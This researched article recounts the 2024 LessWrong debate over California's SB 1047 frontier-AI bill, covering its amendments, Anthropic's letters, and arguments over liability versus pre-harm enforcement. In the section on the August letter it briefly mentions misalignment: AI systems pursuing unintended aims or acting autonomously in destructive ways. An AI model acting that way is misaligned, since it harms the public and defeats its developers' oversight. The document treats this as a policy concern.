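# The LessWrong debate on California's SB 1047, July and August 2024

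## What was SB 1047, and how did the August 2024 amendments change it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. It would have required their developers to publish safety plans, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and would have allowed the state's Attorney General to sue those who did not. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

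The stated aim of SB 1047 was to guard against automated crime, chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, and AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Three groups sponsored the bill, according to *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led organisation.

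Much of the close reading of the bill took place on LessWrong, a public forum for long essays on reasoning and AI risk. No post on SB 1047 seems to have appeared on the Alignment Forum, a sister site with restricted posting that carries technical research on making AI systems do what people intend.

### Who had duties, and what they were

The duties fell mainly on developers of "covered models". The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined these as models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. A company could also become a covered developer by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds. Apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation,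 only a new law could change the dollar thresholds, so no regulator could have extended the bill to a model that cost $50 million to train, however dangerous it looked. In June 2024 the Assembly committee described covered models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

"Critical harm" meant one of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
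- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

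Some LessWrong readers worried that a governor could stretch the last item to cover misinformation. Others answered that courts would hold the state to the wording. The wording supports their view, since the harm from an offensive image is hard to compare with the harm from a nerve agent.

The definition also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a larger software system to which the developer's model had not materially contributed.

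Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and build the ability to shut down every copy under its control. It also had to adopt a safety and security protocol (SSP), a written plan that most of its other duties depended on. The SSP set out the developer's safeguards, its procedure for testing whether the model or modified copies of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions for a shutdown. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer chose the contents, and no state office had to approve them.

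Before releasing a model, or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and make the model's actions traceable. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not lawfully release the model.

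Each year after that, the developer had to review its SSP and safeguards, undergo an independent audit and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to include an estimate of the risk that following the SSP would not be enough.

### The changes of June and July

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Two of the June changes matter for the later debate.

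On 5 June Wiener's own amendments added the $100 million floor. Until then, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computing. That test would have covered smaller models over time, as better training methods let them match 2024 performance. The new floor would instead exempt larger models each year, because $100 million buys more computing every year. Some supporters on LessWrong called this a severe weakening. Others thought it was mild, because dangerous abilities would probably appear first in the most expensive models, which the bill still covered.

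On 18 June, the Assembly privacy committee removed the limited duty exemption. A developer had been exempt from most of the bill's duties if it could give reasonable assurance that its model lacked hazardous capabilities and would not come close to having them, with a margin for later modification. A company behind the leaders could claim the exemption before it started training by showing that its model would be no more capable than a model that already qualified. LessWrong users expected such claims to be routine, since the first models trained with more than 10^26 operations would probably not be dangerous.

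The committee presented the removal of the exemption as one of several amendments that would clarify and strengthen the bill. One supporter on LessWrong disagreed, arguing that it probably made compliance notably more expensive without improving safety. A developer could still claim in its SSP that its model was too weak to do critical harm, and a court might well accept that, but the developer would no longer be exempt from the protocol, the filings and the audits. Companies trailing the leaders therefore lost a quick way to avoid these requirements. The supporter seems right about costs, but it is less certain that safety gained nothing, because the exemption was itself flawed. Nobody knew what would happen to rivals who had relied on one developer's exemption if a court rejected it.

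Another round of amendments followed the Assembly Judiciary Committee's vote on 2 July. These replaced a planned system of state-accredited auditors with a yearly independent audit and expanded whistleblower protections.

### The August amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August with a long list of changes. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, many of them were due to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and some were compromises that somewhat weakened the bill's protections. The amended text appeared on 19 August, and the Assembly amended it again on 22 August.

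The table compares the 3 July draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the final text. Each change in the table also appears in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Nathan Calvin, who was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

| Provision | Text of 3 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | SSP must give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Developer must take "reasonable care" |
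| Regulator | Frontier Model Division (FMD), under a five-member Board of Frontier Models | No FMD; Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member Board |
| Civil penalties for developers | For any violation from 2026 | Only for violations that cause actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety |
| Injunctive relief | Only after harm or on imminent risk; shutdown and deletion named as possible orders | No such condition; shutdown and deletion not named |
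| Yearly filing | Certification under penalty of perjury, to the FMD | Statement of compliance, to the Attorney General |
| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| Safety tests | Specific tests and results named before training | Procedure named before training; tests recorded before release |
| Publication of SSP | Copy to the FMD | Redacted copy to the public; full copy to the Attorney General on request |
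| Prices | Uniform public price lists for model access and computing | Removed |

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care altered what a developer had to show. Under the earlier standard, the developer's plan, if followed, had to give grounds for confidence that no unreasonably risky model would result, though even the July draft said that this did not mean certainty. Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct rather than the outcome. It is the ordinary test in negligence law, where a court asks what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. The final text listed four factors for a court to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the SSP, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the SSPs of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

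In July, the bill let the state fine a developer for any breach, but the state could get an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, only after harm or in the face of imminent danger. The August amendments removed that condition from injunctions and applied it to fines instead. The maximum fine stayed at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model. Injunctions were still not easy to get, since, as Calvin pointed out, existing California law reserves them for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The amendments therefore restricted fines before harm but made injunctions more available, although they are commonly described as a plain retreat from enforcement before harm.

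Dropping perjury did not make it safe to lie to the state, because existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies still applied.

The $10 million floor mattered most to people who build on openly released models. Under the July version, the FMD could have lowered the number of operations that turned a fine-tuner into a regulated developer. Under the August version, nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning could fall under a developer's duties, whatever an agency decided. Read literally, the definition of a "covered model derivative" may also exclude copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, so that the original developer's duties would not cover them either. If so, this was probably a drafting mistake.

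At least one change made the bill stricter. The July version required yearly audits starting in 2028, and the final text moved the start up to 2026.

### What stayed

The amendments kept the core of the bill. Developers still had to write and follow a safety and security protocol (SSP), and the public could now read most of it. They also still had to undergo independent audits and report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or the failure of a critical control, within 72 hours of learning of it.

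Operators of large computing clusters still had to check their customers. When someone rented enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity and means of payment, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, keep the records for seven years and be able to cut the customer off. Unlike developers, operators who broke these rules faced fines even if no harm had occurred. The fines were small, at $50,000 for a first violation and at most $10 million in total for related violations.

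The amended bill also kept whistleblower protection for employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers. They could give the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner evidence that a developer was breaking its duties, or that any AI model, covered or not, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could still seek injunctive relief, for example against a developer that published no SSP.

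### Did the Frontier Model Division really go?

Opponents said that abolishing the FMD was a cosmetic change. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised the bill from the beginning, argued in *SB 1047 is Amended* that the division "still exists in all but name" because the Board of Frontier Models now had most of its important functions. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, in the newsletter From the New World, described the change as renaming the FMD to the Board.

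The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 removed the Frontier Model Division and kept the Board of Frontier Models. The Board was not the division under a new name, because the July draft already contained both, with the division working under the Board's direct supervision.

Ball's version needs more checking. The July draft gave the FMD twelve numbered tasks, and the amendments moved the parts they kept to the existing Government Operations Agency. The agency would reset the operations thresholds each year, issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, and write the rules for auditors. The amendments strengthened this last power, because the FMD could only have published guidance on good auditing, while the agency's regulations would be binding. The Board would have to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect.

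Under the amended bill, developers would send the Attorney General compliance statements, incident reports, and redacted copies of their safety and security protocols and audit reports, with full versions on request. Earlier versions had also given the Attorney General the power to sue, but they had assigned the Frontier Model Division to review every developer's certification each year, publish a summary of its findings, and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. The amended bill gave that work to no one else, and its final text did not require any official to read what developers submitted.

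The amendments removed other powers entirely, including those to charge developers fees, publish anonymised incident reports, issue guidance on when an AI incident might justify a state of emergency, and draft model jury instructions. They also removed an advisory committee on open-source AI. The four factors on reasonable care partly replaced the jury instructions.

The Board grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. No member could hold a financial interest in a company that the Board regulated. The Board was a new body with a veto over the rules, and in 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "a new state agency". Still, "in name only" is an exaggeration, because most of the division's routine work was gone and an older agency would draft the rules.

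Ball's deeper worry was that official guidance would become rules in practice. Developers only had to "consider" the agency's guidance, along with federal guidance and industry practice. But the agency's guidance could set out more specific requirements under the developer's duties, and a court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care would probably ask whether it had followed them. The August amendments kept this feature of the July text.

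## What did Anthropic ask for, and how did LessWrong readers judge its letters?

Many of the August amendments began as requests from Anthropic. The company listed them in a letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The letter was headed "Support if amended", the formal position in California of an organisation that would support a bill only with stated changes.

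Axios (2024) reported the letter two days later. Readers of the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's Suggested SB 1047 Amendments* at first wondered whether the letter was genuine, because it had reached the forum through a link in a chat group. Anthropic settled the question in August by referring to the letter in a second one.

### The July letter

Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support SB 1047 as it stood but considered its core aims worthy. It agreed that companies had too little incentive to manage catastrophic risks on their own, and it wanted to keep the bill's "safety core". It said that developers of the most advanced models should have something like a safety and security protocol (SSP), that the public should get honest information about how the protocol worked, and that developers should have a reason to make it effective. Anthropic already had such a plan, its Responsible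 Scaling Policy, which it had applied to two major product launches. It found the burden reasonable for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

Anthropic wanted to cut back most of the rest of the bill. Under its alternative, the deterrence model, a developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol (SSP) but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to adopt, publish or follow its SSP, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a defect in the SSP contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

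Anthropic made six major and nine minor requests, and promised to support the bill if the legislature granted all of them. If the legislature granted only some, the company said it "may or may not support the bill".

### How much of it Anthropic got

After the August amendments, Zvi Mowshowitz scored Anthropic's requests one by one in *AI #78*, part of a weekly newsletter on AI. The table lists his scores alongside the final text of the bill.

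| Anthropic's request | Final text | Mowshowitz's score |
|---|---|---|
| **Major** | | |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Fines limited, injunctions still available | Mostly |
| Count the quality of the SSP in judging reasonable care | Granted | Yes |
| Abolish the FMD | Granted, but some powers moved to another agency | Yes |
| Drop the rules on uniform prices | Granted | Yes |
| Drop the checks on cloud customers | Checks kept | No |
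| Protect whistleblowers only on false statements and breaches of the SSP | Protection still extends to any unreasonable risk of critical harm | Mostly |
| **Minor** | | |
| Ask for less precision in safety tests | Partly relaxed | Yes |
| Fix wording that might block outside testing | Granted | Yes |
| Remove perjury | Granted | Yes |
| Exempt military and intelligence work from "critical harm", and drop the catch-all item | Catch-all item kept | Yes |
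| Publish a redacted SSP instead of filing it with the FMD | Granted | Yes |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors still covered | Partly |
| Regulate fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million | Partly |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Deletion no longer named | Partly |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | No |

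Mowshowitz thought this was a very good result for a company negotiating so late, when so many other parties could block a deal. Senator Wiener also presented the matter as largely settled, saying in a statement that the amendments had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

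Mowshowitz then called on Anthropic to support the bill publicly. If the company stayed neutral after getting so much, Mowshowitz would trust it less than if it had never become involved.

### The August letter

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom on 21 August that the company now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024).

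Amodei named three main benefits of the bill. Developers would have to adopt safety and security protocols (SSPs) and be honest about them. Some companies had no such plan at the time, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. Developers would also share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their models, with their liability tied to the quality of their SSPs. Finally, the bill would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk, not only in more powerful models.

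The remaining concerns were mostly about enforcement. Amodei worried that the agency's binding rules for auditors, who had to check compliance with the whole bill, might bring back some of the early enforcement that the amendments had removed. He also thought that allowing injunctions before any harm occurred left room for overreach. The legislature had also not addressed complaints about the checks on cloud customers, the 72-hour deadline and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. Amodei expected all these burdens to be manageable if the state applied the law with restraint.

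Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the letter, saying it "isn't an endorsement" but a view of the bill's costs and benefits. Others treated it as support. THE Journal ran the headline *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), and Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account drawn from the bill's supporters, counted Anthropic among the companies that eventually came out in support. Clark's description is more accurate, because Amodei never asked Newsom in the letter to sign the bill.

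Amodei also described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Mowshowitz objected, and estimated that Anthropic had got at least 75% of what it asked for, weighted by importance.

The table supports a figure between the two. Mowshowitz's own scores come to 70% if each "mostly" and "partly" counts as half a request. Some of those scores are generous. The amendments removed the Labor Commissioner's power to sue, according to the legislature's digest of the bill, but they met neither of the two requests on whistleblowers and kept the catch-all item. Scoring these three requests more strictly lowers the total to about 60%.

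Such counts are rough because the requests differed so much in importance. Mowshowitz also believed the public letter only partly matched what Anthropic really wanted. "Halfway" understates the concessions, but not seriously, especially since the legislature had only partly met Anthropic's main request, which concerned enforcement before harm occurs.

### Was Anthropic trying to stop the bill?

LessWrong readers had been arguing about Anthropic's motives since July, and some of their suspicion did not depend on the letters. The LessWrong post *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* pointed out that the company had joined TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047. This is weak evidence of its motives, since companies join trade groups for many reasons and do not agree with every position the groups take.

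An article in Vox made a more serious charge, that Anthropic was lobbying to water down the bill. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Vox that Anthropic wanted to gut the proposed regulator. He also accused the company of "a cynical procedural move", saying it had proposed amendments that touched the subject of every committee in the legislature so that each would get another chance to kill the bill. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the substance of the changes, arguing that the bill as it stood could weaken America's competitive position and that the company wanted to refocus it on the safety of frontier models. One LessWrong reader found the procedural charge the most interesting part of the article and thought it would be "pretty bad" if true.

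The bill's timetable gives the charge little support. The Assembly's privacy committee had approved the bill by 8 votes to 0 on 18 June, and its judiciary committee by 9 to 1 on 2 July, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Three weeks later, Anthropic sent its letter to the Appropriations Committee, the only committee left. For Tegmark's mechanism to work, the legislature would have had to send the amended bill back to committees that had just approved it by wide margins. Instead, the bill went from Appropriations to the full Assembly. The Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August, according to Crouse's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (2024).

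Tegmark was right that Anthropic's requests were broad, since they covered liability, labour law, criminal penalties and cloud computing. But the bill already dealt with all of these subjects, and most of the requests would have removed or narrowed its provisions. The bill was not delayed, and although Anthropic may have hoped it would be, nothing in the letter or the timetable suggests this.

Other readers doubted that self-interest explained Anthropic's conduct. One argued that the bill might have helped the company commercially. The new duties could make running an advanced AI company less profitable, but Anthropic was perhaps better prepared for them than anyone else, and its competitors might have suffered more. A purely selfish Anthropic would then have had some reason to leave the bill alone. Nobody estimated the size of either effect, so the argument mainly shows that Anthropic could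 have had commercial reasons both for and against the bill.

The same reader suggested that Anthropic might sincerely expect a new agency to give bad guidance, and might prefer to leave decisions to companies that already had a financial incentive to avoid catastrophes. A critic answered that companies could always do more than the guidance required, so poor guidance would mostly waste their time. The critic saw the danger of a badly staffed agency as a reason to staff it well, and guessed that the FMD would be worth having even if the chance of good guidance was only 20 to 40%. These are reasons to think that Anthropic was wrong about the agency, but they do not show that its distrust was insincere.

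### How readers received the August letter

Readers received the second letter more warmly. One was "really happy" to see it, and thought that its concerns were fair and that it explained Anthropic's view of the risks clearly. But this reader wished Anthropic had endorsed the bill, and suspected that it had not done so partly because of a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz was also grateful for the letter, and thought its details were favourable enough to the bill to suit a full endorsement.

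Outside the forum, a prominent opponent of the bill responded to the letter by calling for a boycott of Anthropic in a social media post that drew more than 600,000 views. Anthropic therefore took some commercial risk by sending the letter, even though it did not endorse the bill.

Several readers complained that Amodei had written only about misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and had left out misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. This is true of the August letter, but in July Anthropic had named both large-scale misuse and the potential for AI systems "to act autonomously in destructive ways". The omission may therefore reflect what Anthropic thought would persuade a governor rather than a change in its beliefs.

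Amodei wrote that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. One reader could not reconcile this forecast with Anthropic's resistance to early enforcement and to an agency that would have helped the government understand what was happening.

Another reader replied that even if a danger is near, a state agency may not be the right body to handle it. Anthropic might expect to have dangerous models soon but to contain them before smaller companies caught up. Or it might expect other companies to follow closely, in which case the job would need the Defense Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. The reader was not sure of either and offered them only to show that the question was complicated.

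The second possibility fits poorly with what Amodei wrote. He agreed that the federal government might in theory be the best place to handle these issues, but he doubted that Congress would act in time and suggested that California could draw on federal expertise in its own rules. Anthropic's stated objection was that nobody yet knew the best safety practices well enough to prescribe them. Amodei thought prescriptive rules might make more sense in perhaps two or three years, though by Anthropic's own estimates the danger could arrive before then.

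### The dispute returns in 2025

On 28 November 2025 Mikhail Samin, a LessWrong writer, reopened the question in a long post criticizing Anthropic's leadership. Samin claimed that Anthropic had lobbied hard to weaken SB 1047, had tried to kill it, and had behaved better than other AI companies only because its own staff pressured it. According to Samin, the leadership first told employees that a patchwork of state laws would be terrible, then softened its opposition after they pushed back. Samin conceded that the August letter did more good than silence would have.

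Some of Samin's evidence does not match the documents. The post said Anthropic opposed any enforcement before harm and any requirement to have an SSP, but the July letter proposed legally requiring developers to publish an SSP and letting the state act before harm against those that failed to adopt or follow one. Samin also wrote that the legislature had refused only one of Anthropic's requests, the longer deadline for reporting incidents. This repeats Mowshowitz's tally of the nine minor requests and leaves out the six major ones, including a request to drop the checks on cloud customers, which the legislature refused. Samin repeated Tegmark's procedural charge as a public example of an attempt to kill the bill.

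One commenter called the three claims "complicated, false, and false". The commenter considered the first complicated because Anthropic had proposed replacing a strong bill that could not become law with a weaker one that could, and Newsom had vetoed even the weaker one. Another reader objected that strong support from one of the three or so leading companies would surely have improved the bill's chances, and said it was unclear how Anthropic could have been so confident that the original had none. The first commenter answered only that politics at this level required expertise and a lot of specific context.

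In its letters, Anthropic openly asked for a weaker bill, with less enforcement before harm and no new regulator, so "watered down" is a fair description of what it sought, whatever its reasons. The claim that it tried to kill the bill is much harder to support. Anthropic told the governor, in writing and at the decisive moment, that the bill was probably worth having, which would be odd if it wanted a veto. But letters to officials don't rule out a different message in private meetings, and Samin's account of the company's internal debates relies on unnamed sources. An Anthropic employee replied that they had non-public information pointing "in very different directions", but did not share it either. Readers without inside knowledge could not tell which account was right.

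Samin and other readers also noted that the subject line of Amodei's letter to California's governor read only "RE: SB 1047 (Wiener)". Organisations writing to the governor about a bill normally put "Support" or "Oppose" in the subject line, apparently so that staff can sort the letters. Anthropic evidently knew the custom, since it had put its position in the heading of its July letter. When it backed a later California bill, Anthropic (2025) used "endorsing" in the title of its announcement.

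The omission was therefore probably deliberate, and the governor's staff may not have counted the letter as support. Samin inferred that the ambiguity let Anthropic tell Amazon, a major investor, that it had not supported the bill, while telling its employees and people worried about AI risk that it had. Clark's public statement that the letter was not an endorsement counts against this inference, because both audiences could read it.

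## Can penalties after a catastrophe replace enforcement before one?

Anthropic objected mainly to SB 1047's pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state take legal action against a developer before any catastrophe had happened. The company argued in July 2024 that the threat of liability afterwards would work better. LessWrong readers doubted this, mainly because a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company responsible or leave nobody to sue it.

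### The case for deterrence

Anthropic wrote that regulators can enforce best practices in a mature industry, but that in AI safety those practices are still a matter of original research. As an example, it cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting. When they first applied the policy to a product launch, they found many ambiguities.

Anthropic thought developers were best placed to work out something better, because they learn from building and testing the models. The proposed state agency would have had a broad mandate but no firsthand experience of building advanced AI. It might have been wrong about what prevents a catastrophe, and Anthropic warned that overly prescriptive rules risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

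It therefore proposed that developers write their own SSPs and share liability if a defect in one contributes to a catastrophe. A developer that expected to be held liable would have a reason to look for safeguards that work, whatever a regulator believed. People who doubted catastrophic risk could ignore it "at their own peril".

Under this scheme a developer has to answer for what other people do with its model, which is unusual. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, because it had no realistic way to prevent the attack. Anthropic argued that AI is different because a developer can in principle train a model to refuse, and that the developer therefore has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Anthropic saw the bill mostly as a way to clarify this point in tort law, which lets people sue those who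 wrongfully harm them.

But the less anyone knows about best practice, the harder it is for a court to find that a developer fell short of it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identified a similar gap in current law. Victims have to prove negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system does not count as one. Weil preferred strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Neither Anthropic's proposal nor the final bill adopted strict liability. Anthropic expected best practices to emerge as companies published and revised their SSPs, but that helps only if they emerge before the catastrophe.

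### What the state would lose

One LessWrong writer reviewed each request in Anthropic's letter. Under the July draft, the Attorney General could sue a company over a grossly inadequate testing plan before the company had hurt anyone. The writer considered this power the bill's main means of preventing catastrophes, and valuable because some harms are hard to remedy afterwards. But the writer found it "extremely unclear" whether the state would use the power well or impose unjustified burdens, and thought much might depend on who staffed the Frontier Model Division. The writer listed shutdown and deletion among the remedies, but the July draft allowed only a fine for a bad plan alone.

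Anthropic's letter did not say who would judge the quality of a safety and security protocol. If the courts were to do it, the writer was not sure they would do better than an average Frontier Model Division. Companies are less likely to capture a court, but judges will almost certainly not be experts in the field. Expert witnesses can make up for some of that, though a court hears them only after somebody has sued.

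The writer also doubted Anthropic's case for less precise testing procedures. Publishing tests in reproducible detail did not seem more likely to lock in bad ones, and a company that could not easily write down its procedure might not be able to follow it reliably. Anthropic's argument about timing was better, since training can take months and a developer can hardly specify every later test before training starts. The final bill largely reflected this argument.

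Anthropic defended its narrower whistleblower rules by pointing out that existing protections in California's Labor Code would remain. The writer still found it strange to let a company stop employees from telling the Attorney General about a model they reasonably believed to be dangerous. Someone in a large company will eventually raise a false alarm, but the writer thought the answer was to limit the damage from false alarms.

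All these provisions have costs, and the writer thought they made most sense for preventing a disaster that nobody could undo. Anthropic's requests did not look like those of a company mainly concerned with existential risk. The writer was still "pretty uncertain" whether the bill was good or bad, and with all of Anthropic's changes it would have much less effect either way. Because the writer thought more variance was probably good, they would "probably take the gamble with the FMD", though not happily. That preference makes sense mainly if one expects things to go badly otherwise.

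### The developer that cannot pay

A commenter on the same post asked what happens when the damage exceeds everything the developer owns. If a developer has $5 billion and its model contributes to a catastrophe that costs $1 billion, the developer can pay. A precaution that lowers the chance of this catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $10 million to society and saves the developer the same amount in expected damages.

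Now suppose the catastrophe costs $400 billion, which the commenter put at about 1% of the value of the stock market. The same precaution is worth 1% of $400 billion, or $4 billion, to society. But the developer cannot lose more than the $5 billion it has, so the precaution is worth at most 1% of that, or $50 million, to the developer. If the precaution cost $60 million, a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

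This calculation assumes that the developer must pay for any harm it causes. A negligence rule can create a somewhat stronger incentive to take precautions, because a developer that takes reasonable care also avoids liability for the remaining risk. Under that rule, if the precaution cut the risk from 2% to 1%, it could be worth up to $100 million to the developer, which is still only a fortieth of its value to society.

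The gap is smaller for a company as rich as Google. SB 1047 also aimed to stop rich companies from using poor subsidiaries to shield their assets. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and this would frustrate recovery. Such a rule raises the limit on what victims can recover, but the damage from some catastrophes would exceed any company's wealth.

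The commenter concluded that the state had to penalise the risk itself, as it does when a nuclear plant follows unsafe practices without having an accident. Another reader suggested compulsory insurance for a very large sum, which SB 1047 did not require. A developer would then pay for the risk through its premiums, and a precaution that cut expected losses by $4 billion would lower a fair premium by about as much. This works only if the insurer can afford the payout and can tell which precautions reduce the risk. Anthropic said the field lacked that knowledge.

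Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published a proposal for "shared residual liability" among the leading AI companies, modelled on the associations through which American insurers cover claims against a failed competitor. Damages would then be limited by the industry's wealth rather than one company's.

The commenter also thought that several $1 billion catastrophes, months or years before the $400 billion one, could teach developers caution in time. This would not help if AI went quickly from causing no catastrophes to causing enormous ones.

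Weil proposed that courts respond to such warnings with punitive damages on top of compensation. After a near miss, the developer would pay for both the harm it had done and the larger catastrophe it had risked. In the example, if near misses were 100 times as likely as the $400 billion catastrophe, damages of $4 billion for each near miss would make the developer's expected payments equal to the expected harm. A developer with $5 billion could pay that. If near misses were only ten times as likely, the damages would have to be $40 billion, which it could not pay.

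Weil acknowledged this limit in a forum comment, writing that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. One LessWrong reader liked the theory but asked who would set the probabilities, since with billions of dollars at stake everyone involved would have a strong incentive to distort them. Weil (2024) also pointed out in *The limits of liability* that safety research benefits everyone, including competitors, so companies will do too little of it even if they have to pay for the harm they cause. Weil still wanted liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance.

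Erdil (2024), in *Liability regimes for AI*, asked which party should be liable when several contribute to a harm. The choice may not matter in principle, because a gun shop that must pay for shootings can require its customers to buy insurance, which passes the cost to the people who create the risk. But if the law makes only the shooter liable, this fails because most shooters cannot pay for the harm they cause. Compulsory insurance does not solve the problem, since a shooter can steal the gun.

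Erdil concluded that when a technology can do enormous harm, liability should fall on the biggest company involved, even though this favours big companies over small ones. When the likely harms are small, liability should usually fall on users, who can often prevent them most easily. On this view, people disagree about AI liability mostly because they disagree about the size of the risks.

Erdil's analysis supports Anthropic's view that developers should share responsibility for misuse, but not the idea that liability is enough. Even the biggest companies could not pay the damages if billions of people died, and Erdil accepted that this might call for other forms of regulation. SB 1047 would also have restricted the kind of bargaining Erdil described, because it would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to users in exchange for access to a model. A developer could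 still have raised its prices or bought insurance.

### Was the agency worth the gamble?

If liability cannot deal with the largest harms, enforcement before a catastrophe has to be better than nothing. One critic of Anthropic guessed that the FMD would be worth having even with only a 20 to 40% chance of giving good guidance, if its guidance would otherwise be merely useless. The critic had not done the calculation, which is short.

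Let *p* be the chance of good guidance, *B* the net benefit if the guidance is good, and *C* the cost in wasted time and money if it is useless. The agency is worth having if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *B*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If the agency has a 20% chance of giving good guidance, the benefit of good guidance must be more than four times the cost of useless guidance, or more than one and a half times if the chance is 40%. This is easy to meet for a catastrophe that would cost $400 billion. Good guidance that lowered its chance by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $400 million, so even at a 20% chance of success, the agency would be worth having as long as useless guidance cost less than $100 million.

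But the estimate leaves out harmful guidance, which was Anthropic's main worry. Suppose guidance has a 20% chance of being good, a 70% chance of being useless and a 10% chance of being harmful, and that the damage from harmful guidance equals the benefit of good guidance. For guidance to be worthwhile on average, that benefit must be more than seven times the cost of useless guidance. If good and harmful guidance are equally likely, no benefit is large enough.

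The critic argues that companies can always do more than the guidance requires, which is plausible for a company that already takes the risks seriously. Bad guidance could do more damage at a company that wanted only to satisfy the regulator, or if courts came to treat the guidance as the standard of reasonable care. The critic's conclusion is reasonable if harmful guidance is unlikely, but the numbers do not show that it is.

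Another reader argued that new agencies take two or three years to set up, so if very powerful AI was also two or three years away, the state could not wait for best practices to settle before starting one.

### What the amended bill could still prevent

Even without the FMD and most early fines, the final text required an SSP to set out protections that would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care. A developer with an empty plan would have broken the law, and the Attorney General could have sought an injunction or a court declaration before any harm occurred. The yearly auditor had to check compliance with the same duties, and so could have criticised a weak plan or a failure to follow the plan.

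One LessWrong reader thought the bill might reduce the risk mainly through transparency, because published safety and security protocols would help officials and the public notice dangerous capabilities or poor safety plans. The reader acknowledged that companies could write documents that sound good and reveal little, for example by playing down the danger of a model that can do original AI research, and that officials would need enough expertise to see through this. The reader still thought more transparency was a step in the right direction, and that nobody should expect one bill to solve every problem.

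The same reader was enthusiastic about the rules for whistleblowers. Developers had to let employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with uninvolved directors every quarter. This would help an employee who did not know whom to approach, but a report to the government might achieve nothing if officials lacked the time or knowledge to act on it.

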